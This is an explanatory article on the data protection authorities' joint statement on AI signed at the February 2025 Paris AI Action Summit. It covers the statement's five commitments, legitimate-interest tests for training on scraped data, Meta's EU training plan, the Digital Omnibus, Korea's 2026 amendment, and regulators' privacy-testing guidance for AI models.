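# The data protection authorities' joint statement on AI at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

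## The CNIL, the Paris summit and the signing of the joint statement

On 11 February 2025, officials from the data protection authorities of France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia signed a short joint statement in Paris on how organisations that build artificial intelligence should handle personal data. They signed it at a side event of the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that France hosted on 10 and 11 February. The statement contains five commitments, on the legal grounds for training AI, safety measures, monitoring, legal certainty and cooperation with other regulators. The CNIL (2025), the French authority, announced that the statement had twenty signatories by September 2025.

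### What a data protection authority does

A data protection authority is an independent public body that supervises how organisations use personal data, which is any information, public or not, about an identified or identifiable person. According to the European Commission's *Enforcement* page, every EU member state must have at least one to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful ground for using personal data, which is a reason the law recognises, such as the person's consent.

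The authorities can demand access to data, order an organisation to erase it, impose a fine or ban the processing, according to *Data protection authority (DPA)*, a guide from the EU research project PANELFIT. The CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés) can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The CNIL's fines for 2025 totalled about €487 million, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), but nearly all of that came from two cases about cookies and advertising, against Google and Shein.

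AI falls within these powers because most AI systems were created from personal data and continue to use it, according to Thomas Dautieu, the CNIL's director of legal support, in the annual report. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's authorities agree on common positions, concluded that the GDPR also applies in many cases to finished models trained on personal data, because they can memorise some of it. A company that collects text from the web to train a chatbot may therefore have to answer to a data protection authority even in a country with no law on AI.

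The first five signatories apply four different bodies of law. France and Ireland both apply the GDPR, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

| Authority | Main law it applies | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France | GDPR and the French data protection act | Marie-Laure Denis, President |
| Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | Haksoo Ko, Chairperson |
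| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), United Kingdom | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | John Edwards, Commissioner |
| Data Protection Commission (DPC), Ireland | GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Dale Sunderland, Data Protection Commissioner |
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia | Privacy Act 1988 | Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner |

Two of the five have since left these posts. Kyung Hee Song now chairs the Korean commission (PIPC, 2026), and Edwards resigned in June 2026 (ICO, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, replaced the British office on 30 September 2026 and took over its functions and powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

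### The CNIL's programme around the summit

The summit was not an obvious place to promote data protection. Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*, described a shift from the safety focus of the earlier summits in the UK and Seoul to investment and adoption. President Macron wanted to convey optimism, and his government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Caroli counted about 100 side events around the official meeting, over some ten days.

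The CNIL used a number of these events to argue that developing AI is compatible with protecting personal data, which its annual report gives as the aim of the whole effort. The CNIL's programme, *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), lists Denis in a round table at the summit itself, in the Grand Palais, on cyberattacks and on using AI to protect democracies against the manipulation of information. The CNIL's event of 23 January was closer to its daily business. Held with the universities of Caen Normandie and Paris-Saclay, it brought researchers and industry professionals together to discuss how to protect people's voices and images from fraud and misuse by AI.

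CNIL staff attended at least four events on 11 February. At a business day held by the trade association France Digitale at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, the CNIL briefed companies on their duties under the EU's AI Act, the general law on AI whose rules take effect in stages. The national cybersecurity agency, the consumer and competition directorate and the enterprise directorate also took part, and the speakers planned to cover how French bodies would share enforcement of the Act. Félicien Vallet, who headed the CNIL's AI department, was to speak at the International Chamber of Commerce about regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which an organisation tests a product under a regulator's guidance or with limited exemptions. Michel Combot, the CNIL's technology director, was due at a law firm's discussion of confidence in AI.

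The CNIL had already taken part in smaller events: a discussion of Franco-German cooperation at the German embassy on 21 January, a congress of the liberal professions on 31 January, and a round table on AI and social dialogue on 7 February. It also issued two recommendations for AI developers on 7 February. Most of this work was explanation and advocacy for a French audience. The international text came from the fourth event of 11 February.

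### The roundtables at the OECD

The PIPC and the CNIL held that event jointly with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, at the OECD's Paris headquarters. The two authorities had already been working together under an October 2022 agreement. Digital Policy Alert's *Declared 3rd Korea-France AI Policy Council meeting* records one of their regular meetings, in September 2024, where they exchanged information on a Korean model for assessing AI risks and on French advice about deploying generative AI.

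The OECD calendar listed two roundtables for the morning, from 9:30 to 12:45. The OECD hosted the first, on access to data and data sharing, and launched a report on the subject there. The PIPC and the CNIL hosted the second, "Trustworthy and Accountable Data Governance in the AI Age". According to the OECD's event page, the organisers aimed to advance the policy discussion and thereby make privacy regulation "a strategic cornerstone for the governance of trustworthy AI".

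The fullest eyewitness account is *Notes from the IAPP Europe* by Kate Colleary, who represents the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, in Ireland. She listed participants from the EDPB and ten countries: the five whose authorities signed, plus Estonia, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Slovenia. According to a preview in Asia Business Daily, *PIPC Hosts Side Event at AI Summit*, Estonia and Singapore were due to describe their government-wide data strategies.

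The authorities mostly reported on their own work, and their emphases differed. The Korean officials described an internal task force on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and a regulatory sandbox in which developers had used recordings of real victims' voices to build AI models against phishing. The CNIL focused on the GDPR requirements that developers find hard to meet: collecting no more data than they need, having a lawful ground, and telling people about it, especially when the data is scraped from the web. It pointed to its guidelines, its own sandbox and technologies that let developers work with data while exposing less of it.

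The Irish speakers talked most about enforcement. They rejected the idea that a regulator must choose between innovation and rights, and offered companies an "open door" before launch. But they recalled that the DPC had gone to the High Court in 2024 to halt one company's processing. They also cited an organisation that had skipped the preparatory work and then failed to carry out the transparency and opt-out measures it had itself identified. The DPC's questions had also led to the EDPB's opinion of December 2024. The obvious explanation for Ireland's emphasis on enforcement is that many large technology companies have their European base in Dublin, which makes the DPC their lead supervisor in the EU.

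The UK's ICO named online tracking and advertising, children, and AI and biometrics as its three priorities. Its officials said that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. This lawful ground doesn't require consent, but the organisation must weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The officials also stressed cooperation among British regulators, since nobody could foresee what AI agents would bring. The Australian officials said that their country had no law specific to AI, but that its existing laws applied to AI. The OAIC had recently issued guidance on using commercial AI products and on scraping public personal information.

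Korean coverage of the meeting reports a sharper conclusion than Colleary does. According to Asia Business Daily's *Five Countries Including Korea, England, and France Take Steps*, which relays a PIPC announcement, the participants agreed that uncertainty was the biggest obstacle to AI innovation and that regulation itself was not the problem. They favored a principle-based approach with support such as sandboxes. Ko added that AI agents and services running on people's own devices were increasing the uncertainty, and said there was an urgent need to make different countries' privacy rules work together.

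The view that uncertainty is the main obstacle is convenient for regulators, since it means their rules are not the main problem and gives them more to do. But principles leave more to interpretation than detailed rules do, so an authority that prefers principles has to supply a lot of guidance before companies feel more certain. Colleary's account does not include this claim about uncertainty, and neither does the text that the five authorities signed.

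The signing followed from these discussions. The joint statement and the Irish announcement, the Data Protection Commission's *Data protection authorities sign joint declaration on AI* (2025), are both dated 11 February. At least one trade publication article, GRC Report's *Five Data Protection Authorities Commit to Privacy-Protecting AI Governance*, wrongly dates the signing to 6 February, when the CNIL's programme of that date still listed it as upcoming. The error may have come from the CNIL's dates for the summit, 6 to 11 February, which included the surrounding week.

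### The text and its legal force

According to the Asia Business Daily preview, the Korean commission wrote the draft and based it on its own August 2023 policy, which favours general principles and regulation that varies with risk. The preview appears to draw on the PIPC's publicity, and neither the CNIL nor the DPC named a drafter when they announced the signing. Still, nobody has contradicted the claim, and the statement's emphasis on sandboxes and proportionate measures is consistent with it.

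The CNIL's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025) opens with four numbered paragraphs of reasoning. In the first, the signatories contrast the opportunities of AI with its risks to privacy and data protection, and with the risks of discrimination, misinformation and "hallucination", the confident production of false statements by AI systems. They say that discrimination, misinformation and hallucination "often" result from inappropriate data processing. This overstates the role of data processing in hallucination, which also arises from the way language models generate text, whatever the quality of their training data, but it does bring the problem within the reach of data protection authorities.

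The next paragraph calls for privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the planning stage, and for internal controls that last through the system's whole life. Then come five reasons why data processing in AI has become so complex:

- Organisations use AI in many sectors, from health and education to public security.
- The work passes through many hands around the world, including dataset creators, model providers, hosting platforms, annotators and the organisations that put a system into use.
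- The technology needs vast amounts of data.
- The processing is hard to control, which raises the need for transparency.
- The technology changes very fast.

The signatories therefore conclude in the fourth paragraph that citizens and businesses need legal certainty and that the rules should stay flexible enough for innovation. They do not discuss what to do when these two aims conflict.

The authorities make five commitments. They will develop a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for training AI in their jurisdictions. They will exchange information on safety measures, which should be based on scientific evidence and suit the use in question. They will continue to monitor the technical and social effects of AI, drawing on expertise from academia, business and non-governmental organisations. They will reduce legal uncertainty and secure room for innovation, possibly through sandboxes.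 They will also work more closely with other regulators, such as those for competition, consumer protection and intellectual property.

The joint statement is not legally binding, so a company cannot breach it and a citizen cannot invoke it in court. It sets no deadline or budget, requires no progress reports and creates no secretariat. The wording is loose even for a text of this kind. Outside experts are to contribute "when possible", measures "may include" sandboxes, and clear standards for training data "should be developed", with no indication of who would develop them. In its *Annual report* announcement for 2025, the CNIL described its resources as constrained against a growing workload, so any joint project has to compete with complaints and investigations for staff.

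Supporters of non-binding statements usually begin by noting that regulators cannot rewrite their own statutes. Each of the five must apply the law its legislature passed. A treaty to harmonise those laws would take years, and governments may not want one. In Privacy Daily's *Global Privacy Harmonization Challenging, Italian Data Protection Official Says* (2025), the Italian official, Cerrina Feroni, attributed part of the difficulty of harmonisation to different legal traditions, some of which lean towards voluntary compliance. Regulators do have discretion over how they interpret broad terms, what guidance they publish and which cases they pursue. A non-binding statement can make those choices more consistent, and it gives staff a mandate to contact their counterparts abroad. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *DP regulators focus on AI innovation and collaboration*, found the cooperation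 encouraging for global businesses, which would prefer not to deal with five interpretations of similar rules.

Both positions are partly right, and they are compatible. The statement's lack of legal force is a serious weakness only if the statement did not change what the authorities did afterwards, and readers cannot tell from the text whether it did.

### The claim to a leading role

In the clause introducing the commitments, the signatories highlight the authorities' "leading role in shaping data governance to address AI's evolving challenges". They give no argument for this role, but a longer text from four months earlier contains one. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, a group of regulators from seven large advanced economies, met in Rome on 11 October 2024 and adopted their *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024). They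 described themselves as "key figures in the AI governance landscape" and wrote that governments must include them in AI governance "by design", echoing the "by design" principle that they urge developers to follow.

The authorities gave five reasons. Personal data is at the core of AI development, and they already supervise it. Their work centres on individual rights. They have long applied the principles of fairness, accountability, transparency and security, which AI policy has since adopted. They can examine a system during development, before a problem spreads. They also have relevant experience, including investigations of AI providers. The authorities stressed their independence from outside influence and asked policymakers for enough money and staff. The Paris text does not repeat the request for resources.

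The French and British authorities belong to both groups. EDPS's *G7 Roundtable 2024* (2024), a press release from the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, lists them among the participants in Rome. Ireland, South Korea and Australia are not G7 members. The Paris statement probably draws on the Rome statement, but this is not certain. The five signatories did not cite the Rome statement, and Asia Business Daily described the authorities' leading role as one of the elements of Korean policy that the PIPC had written into its draft.

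The authorities making this claim stand to gain from it. Slaughter and May suggested that they wanted to avoid looking like "AI blockers" to their governments, and that each may hope to become the lead AI regulator in its country. The French case fits, since Dautieu expected in the 2025 annual report that the CNIL would become responsible for most of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The argument from Rome is strong for the collection and use of training data, where the authorities have powers and experience. It is much weaker for dangers that do not depend on personal data, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

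### The leaders' statement

Governments endorsed a separate document at the same summit, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It deals with access to AI, sustainability, jobs and international cooperation, and announces a platform for public-interest AI. It does not contain the words "privacy" or "personal data". The number of signatories varies with what people count. Caroli gave 61 countries and regional blocs. The Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) text lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Another version has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face and lists Estonia twice.

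The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Deutsche Welle). Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and criticised the GDPR for the compliance costs it places on smaller companies. The five authorities signed their joint statement elsewhere in Paris the same day. A spokesman for the British prime minister gave different reasons for not signing the declaration, saying that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

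Of the five countries whose regulators signed the joint statement, France, Ireland, South Korea and Australia also signed the leaders' statement, and only the UK did not. The ICO did not need the government's agreement because it was independent of ministers. Edwards's signature did not contradict the government's position, since the British objections to the leaders' statement had nothing to do with data protection.

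## The first commitment, on lawful grounds for training AI with personal data

In the fifth paragraph of the joint statement, which the CNIL published, the five authorities commit to a "shared understanding" of the lawful grounds for processing data in AI training "in our respective jurisdictions". The last phrase limits the commitment, because each authority still applies its own statute.

The authorities name three lawful grounds (consent, contractual necessity and legitimate interest) and allow for others. They also list four factors that deserve attention: the specific purpose of the AI development, the characteristics of the data it needs, what the people concerned reasonably expect, and the measures that reduce the risk to them.

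A developer that trains on text from the open web can seldom rely on consent or contract, because it has no contact with most of the people who wrote the text. Most of the legal argument about training therefore concerns legitimate interests. The four factors are close to what European regulators already examine under that ground.

### The three steps of the legitimate interests test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the most detailed official account of how the test applies to AI. The Irish DPC requested it in September 2024 and told the Board that national authorities had no harmonised position on the subject. The Board adopted the opinion on 17 December, eight weeks before the signing in Paris. A developer must pass all three steps of the test and keep a record of its reasoning.

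1. **A legitimate interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and a system to detect fraud. Most commercial developers can pass this step.
2. **Necessity.** The processing must achieve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it just as effectively. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, the developer may not use personal data. The amount of data also has to be proportionate.
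3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

The Board spends most of its analysis on the balancing step. It considers how revealing the data is, how many people the processing affects, whether any of them are children, and what could happen to those people later. It weighs benefits to them in the developer's favour and large-scale scraping, the automated copying of web pages, against the developer, partly because people who feel watched may censor themselves.

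People's reasonable expectations also play "a key role". Relevant circumstances include whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, whether the person knows their data is online, and the website's privacy settings. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy doesn't by itself determine what people can reasonably expect.

If people's interests and rights outweigh the developer's interests, the developer can add safeguards, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count. People also have a right to object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. That right is hard to honour after training because a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a finished model. The Board suggests offering an unconditional opt-out before training and leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data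 and using it.

The Board gave authorities a list of considerations to apply case by case, but did not decide whether training on scraped data passes the test. Two authorities could therefore follow the opinion and still disagree about the same model, which limits the legal certainty that the signatories said businesses need.

If a developer trains a model without lawful grounds and the model still contains personal data, its later use may be unlawful too. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the Board considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation, though the authority can still punish the breach itself.

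### One developer under four bodies of law

Suppose a company copies public posts from a large forum to train a language model for a chatbot. Most posts are about gardening, football or car repairs, but some members write about their own or other people's illnesses.

Under the GDPR, the company passes the first step if it describes the chatbot properly. To show necessity, it has to explain why it needs this many posts and why licensed, synthetic or anonymised text would not work as well. It probably doesn't need usernames or email addresses, since a writer's identity rarely matters in training a language model, and the Board suggests replacing such details with fake ones.

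The balancing step is harder. Members knew that strangers could read their posts, but somebody who answered a question about tomatoes in 2009 was writing for other gardeners and has never dealt with the company. The company's case improves if it excludes sensitive sections of the forum, respects instructions to automated crawlers, collects posts only from a limited period and runs an opt-out list. With those measures, it would probably pass the balancing step for ordinary posts. It would probably fail if it scraped a support forum for victims of abuse, even a publicly readable one.

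Legitimate interests alone cannot justify using the health posts, because Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data additional protection. One exception covers information that a person has manifestly made public about themselves. It may cover a member's post about her own diabetes on an open page, but not her post about a neighbour's diabetes.

British law has the same three steps, so the analysis barely changes. The ICO had already gone further than the EDPB by concluding, in its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, that legitimate interests was the only ground available for training generative models on scraped data. It also pressed developers to show that scraping was necessary, since a publisher could collect data from people openly and license it. The forum company would have to explain why it had not sought a licence. A 2025 British statute created a list of "recognised"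 legitimate interests that need no balancing, such as preventing crime, but training AI is not among them.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act also has a legitimate interests ground, but it requires the developer's interest to clearly take precedence over people's rights, whereas under the GDPR that interest prevails unless those rights override it. An evenly balanced case could therefore succeed in France and fail in Korea. The Korean act also requires the processing to be substantially related to the developer's interest and stay within a reasonable scope. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the PIPC's 2024 guidance on publicly available data accepted that developers could rely on this ground if they took suitable safeguards. Health information generally needs separate consent or specific legal permission.

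Australia has no equivalent ground, because its Privacy Act doesn't require organisations to choose from a list of lawful grounds. A company may collect ordinary personal information if this is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities. It must collect the information lawfully and fairly, and directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The OAIC warned developers in October 2024 that they aren't free to use information just because it is public, and that covert scraping may be unfair. A company generally needs consent to collect health information, and the act has no general exception for information that people have made public. Many small businesses, however, are exempt from the act.

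So Australian law is looser than the GDPR on the tomato post, where it requires no formal balancing, and stricter on the member's description of her own diabetes. A developer therefore cannot comply in all five countries by following the law of the strictest one.

A shared understanding can still help this company prepare much of its evidence only once. The authorities can agree that a public post remains personal data and that a site's objection to scraping matters, and they can agree on which techniques adequately remove names. But they cannot create a legitimate interests ground in Australia, remove the word "clearly" from the Korean test or waive a consent requirement. The four factors in the joint statement are probably more useful across borders than the three named grounds, because people's reasonable expectations matter even under Australian law when an organisation wants to reuse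 their information for a new purpose.

### The guidance that followed

The CNIL published its guidance on legitimate interests on 19 June 2025, four months after the signing. It considered that this ground would often suit private developers and that the law did not forbid scraping as such. The EDPB had offered respect for a site's crawler instructions as an example of a safeguard, but the CNIL was firmer and told developers to leave out sites that clearly object through such instructions or through a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. It also expected developers to define their collection criteria in advance, filter out kinds of data they don't need and delete irrelevant data that gets through. It suggested further safeguards, including the exclusion of health forums and sites used mainly by children. In France, the company in the example is therefore fairly clearly expected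 to leave out the forum if it blocks crawlers.

The PIPC followed in August 2025 with its guidelines on personal data processing for generative AI. They cover the stages of development, from setting a purpose to running the finished system, and distinguish between sources of data. A developer using public data may be able to rely on legitimate interests. A company that wants to train on data it already holds about its users must first check whether training falls within, or is reasonably related to, the purpose for which it collected the data. If not, it needs a new ground, such as consent. The PIPC (2026) presented the guidelines to other authorities on 30 June 2026 as one of its measures to reduce legal uncertainty.

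These documents fall under the first commitment but did not necessarily result from it, since the authorities were already moving in a similar direction. The CNIL had put a draft of its guidance out for consultation in June 2024, and the British and Australian authorities had made their positions public before the Paris signing. The clearest joint product on the subject is a resolution on training data that a larger group, the Global Privacy Assembly, adopted in September 2025.

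### Meta's plan to train on European posts

The hardest test of the Irish authority's approach began in spring 2024, before the statement. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told European users that it would train AI on their public posts, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta needed consent. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request, and the DPC sent its questions to the EDPB in September.

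Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, starting on 27 May. It would use public posts and comments by adults, along with people's conversations with its AI assistant. On 21 May the DPC described changes that Meta had made after the DPC's review, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more notice before training and measures to strip identifying details. The DPC neither formally approved the training nor tried to stop it. It asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

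noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter a week earlier. Its best argument was about necessity. A company that scrapes strangers' posts cannot realistically ask them for consent, but Meta can put a question on every user's screen. noyb also pointed out that people who had never joined Facebook appear in other people's posts, and that an objection after training may come too late. There is some support for its position in the EDPB opinion, which cites a 2023 judgment against Meta by the EU's Court of Justice. The court found it doubtful that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing and its impact on them.

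On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a German consumer association's request for an urgent injunction against Meta. After a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and had no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. It gave weight to Meta's safeguards and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. This was an interim decision by one national court, so a different result was still possible in full proceedings or before the Court of Justice.

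The disagreement is about which goal the data must be necessary for. If Meta is entitled to aim for the best model it can build from all its users' public posts, asking for consent is less effective, because many people will refuse or ignore the request. If a good enough model would satisfy Meta's interest, posts from users who consent might be enough. The EDPB's phrase "just as effectively" favours Meta, but an authority could still find the volume of data disproportionate.

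Meta's plan also shows how far two authorities can differ under almost identical laws. The ICO did not block Meta from resuming its British plan in September 2024, though it stressed that it had given no regulatory approval. Training on EU users' data began eight months later. The joint statement, issued midway through that period, was non-binding and did not resolve the difference.

The Irish authority has continued to treat such cases individually. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, its AI model.

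### Europe's Digital Omnibus

Legislators have since taken up the question that the authorities were trying to answer by interpreting existing law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment, Article 88c, would state in the GDPR that AI developers and operators may rely on legitimate interests. The Commission's version kept the balancing test and added an unconditional right to object.

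The member states changed their minds about the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that it was rejected in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that by 21 May the draft again covered legitimate interests, in new wording. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October with a renumbered Article 88bis.

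According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new article would allow organisations to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under the existing Article 6(1)(f). noyb's *AI* (2026) called the result a "digital expropriation" and argued that it would make processing for AI automatically lawful, including the processing of data about people who had never been customers of an AI company. The group also objected that the Council's safeguards merely refer to duties that the GDPR already imposes. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne defended the package, arguing that it would reduce compliance costs while maintaining established policy goals, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

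*Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary published in June, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from noyb about the Commission's original text. It argued that developers can already invoke legitimate interests and would still have to assess each case, so the practical gain would be small. This reading fits the Council's reference to Article 6(1)(f) better than noyb's does, because that provision contains the necessity and balancing requirements. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. An ordinary right to object, which depends on a person's particular situation, is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed. A specific article on AI could also encourage courts to give the developer's interest more weight.

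According to noyb, Germany supported the change, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The two accounts may be compatible, since Rudl linked Germany's objections to the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

None of this is law yet. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political camps were still far apart in early October. Final negotiations can begin only after Parliament has settled its position. Of the five original signatories, only the French and Irish authorities would have to apply the new article.

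### Korea's new law

South Korea has gone further. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) announced that parliament had adopted special provisions for AI development on 20 August 2026. Korean law already let developers use personal data if they anonymised or pseudonymised it by removing or replacing identifying details. The new provisions respond to industry concerns, noted by the law firm Shin & Kim, that video, audio and images treated this way often produce models that perform poorly. For example, blurred faces are of little use in training a delivery robot to predict where pedestrians will walk.

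The patent attorney 권 explained in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026) that some services that needed original recordings could until now test them only inside a regulatory sandbox. The amendment turns that temporary permission into a general procedure. According to MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026), the developer must have collected the data lawfully, pseudonymised or anonymised data must be insufficient, and the project must serve a public or social need. The PIPC must also review and approve the use, and the developer must adopt stronger safeguards.

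A developer that meets these conditions can use the data without consent and for purposes other than the one it was collected for, as *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (Min, 2026) explained before the final vote. The law therefore mainly helps organisations that already hold data, such as a hospital with scans or a telephone company with recordings of fraudulent calls. The company in the forum example would still need a lawful way to collect the posts.

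A European developer carries out the legitimate interests test itself and may have to defend the result later, while a Korean developer using the new procedure must first get approval from the PIPC. Prior approval gives approved projects more certainty and lets the regulator refuse a bad one before any harm occurs. But it takes time, and much depends on how the PIPC interprets "public or social need", which is broad enough to cover many commercial products.

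The amended act takes effect on 9 March 2027. The PIPC published a draft decree with the details on 23 November 2026, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* (박, 2026). Under the draft, developers would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy it once they no longer need it.

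## Safety measures, monitoring, legal certainty and cooperation between regulators

### Safety measures

In paragraph 6 of the joint statement, the authorities promise to exchange information and reach a shared understanding of "proportionate safety measures". They almost certainly meant measures that stop an AI system from leaking or misusing information about people. This is narrower than the meaning "safety" often has in AI policy, which is preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The statement is about personal data, and the French authority, the CNIL, rendered the phrase as "appropriate security measures" in its summary, *Data governance and AI* (2025).

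One example is the PIPC's AI Privacy Risk Management Model, a procedure for managing risk published on 19 December 2024. According to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Unveils AI Privacy Risk Management Model*, a company first identifies what kind of AI it is building and for what use. It then lists the privacy risks, estimates how likely and severe each one is, decides which are acceptable and chooses measures to reduce the rest. The law firm Shin & Kim noted that the procedure covers only privacy risks, and that developers and service providers are expected to adapt it to their own services.

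A company whose customer-service chatbot sometimes repeats customers' phone numbers could remove the numbers from the training data, train the model further to withhold them, or filter its answers. The PIPC suggests all three techniques. It also recommends organisational measures, such as recording where training data came from and having a "red team" attack the system to find leaks. The PIPC researched how well such techniques work on Korean language models, which is the kind of evidence that paragraph 6 calls for. Companies use the procedure voluntarily.

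The CNIL finalised two comparable pieces of guidance in July 2025. The first, *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (current English version, 2026), starts from Article 32 of the GDPR, which ties the required level of security to the risks, the costs and the state of the art. For example, a tool for medical diagnosis needs stronger measures than one that lets shoppers try on dresses virtually.

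The CNIL also points out that attackers may get at training data more easily through an ordinary software flaw than through a sophisticated attack on the model. Much of its advice is therefore conventional, such as restricting access, encrypting backups and recording changes to the dataset. Some is specific to AI, such as checking downloaded models for backdoors. The CNIL calls its list indicative and leaves each organisation to decide which measures its risks require.

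The second piece of guidance addresses a harder technical problem, which is how to tell whether a finished model has memorised personal data. If someone could extract personal data by means "reasonably likely to be used", the GDPR applies to the model, and companies that distribute or use it take on duties too. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for developers:

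1. Look for warning signs. These include names or faces in the training data, duplicated records, people with unusual characteristics, and a model that is very large in relation to its training data.
2. Attack the model, starting with easy methods. A tester might prompt a chatbot to recite its training data, or try to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.
3. Document the result. The developer can treat the model as anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant.

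One of the CNIL's examples is a neural network that learns to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the network may make much more confident predictions on data from those households. An attacker could use that confidence to discover whose data the developer had collected. With a model that predicts lung cancer, the same weakness could reveal a patient's illness.

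A developer whose model fails testing can still build it into a system with strong safeguards, such as filters on its answers. Using that system may then fall outside the GDPR, but the developer has to test the whole system against attacks as well. The CNIL warns that the absence of warning signs doesn't rule out memorisation, and that a model that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. Testing therefore can't fully prove that a model contains no personal data.

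The authorities promised a shared understanding, but the Korean and French documents are separate national products. The authorities have exchanged some information, and a webinar is enough to meet their promise to "exchange information". At its webinar of 30 June 2026, the PIPC presented the risk procedure and its guidelines on generative AI to working groups of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities. British, Brazilian, Croatian and Ghanaian officials also spoke. The signatories named no specific safety measure in paragraph 6, so they cannot be faulted for failing to agree on one.

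### Monitoring with outside experts

In paragraph 7 the authorities promise to monitor the technical and social effects of AI continuously, using their own expertise and that of NGOs, universities, businesses and other public bodies "when possible". That qualifier comes at the end of the sentence and most naturally applies to the use of expertise, so an authority that never consulted an NGO could say that it had not been possible. The promise to monitor is not qualified in this way, but the authorities did not promise to publish what they find.

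PANAME, a project the CNIL (2025) described in July 2025, illustrates what such monitoring can involve. It aims to build a software library that tests whether a model processes personal data. The CNIL's partners are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms (PEReN) and a privacy research programme. The library could help small developers, who may not have the skills to run the attacks that the CNIL's guidance calls for.

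The CNIL has also been working since summer 2024 with researchers from Sciences Po and the economics and statistics centre CREST on explainability, the study of how to make an AI system's results understandable to people. The project combines mathematical analysis with social science. Another CNIL tool traces the lineage of openly published models, which other developers can download, modify and republish. If a model turned out to have memorised personal data, the tool could help people find the models derived from it.

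These are French projects, and the explainability research began before the signing. The first five signatories do not appear to have published a joint monitoring report. The CNIL and the PIPC made a joint poster on generative AI and privacy that tells users how to protect their data, but this isn't monitoring. According to Digital Watch's *France and South Korea team up on AI data protection*, the poster builds on the two authorities' 2022 agreement.

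### Legal certainty and the CNIL's recommendations

In paragraph 8 the authorities promise to reduce legal uncertainty and "secure space for innovation". The CNIL had given a good example of how to do this on 7 February 2025, four days before the signing, when it issued two recommendations, one on informing people and one on respecting their rights. Its announcement, *AI and GDPR* (2025), also summarises its position on several other GDPR principles.

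The GDPR requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal data. This is awkward for the developer of a general-purpose model, which might later be used to translate letters, write software or summarise medical notes. The CNIL accepts that such a developer cannot list every use in advance. The developer may instead describe the type of system and give examples of its main functions.

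Data minimisation means that an organisation may use only the data it needs. The CNIL says developers may still use very large training datasets, but should generally select and clean the data to avoid processing personal data unnecessarily. They may keep training data for a long time if they can justify it and keep the data secure. The CNIL had in mind datasets that took a lot of money and scientific work to build, some of which become standards for other researchers. Developers may also often reuse existing datasets if the data was not collected unlawfully and the new use is compatible with the original purpose.

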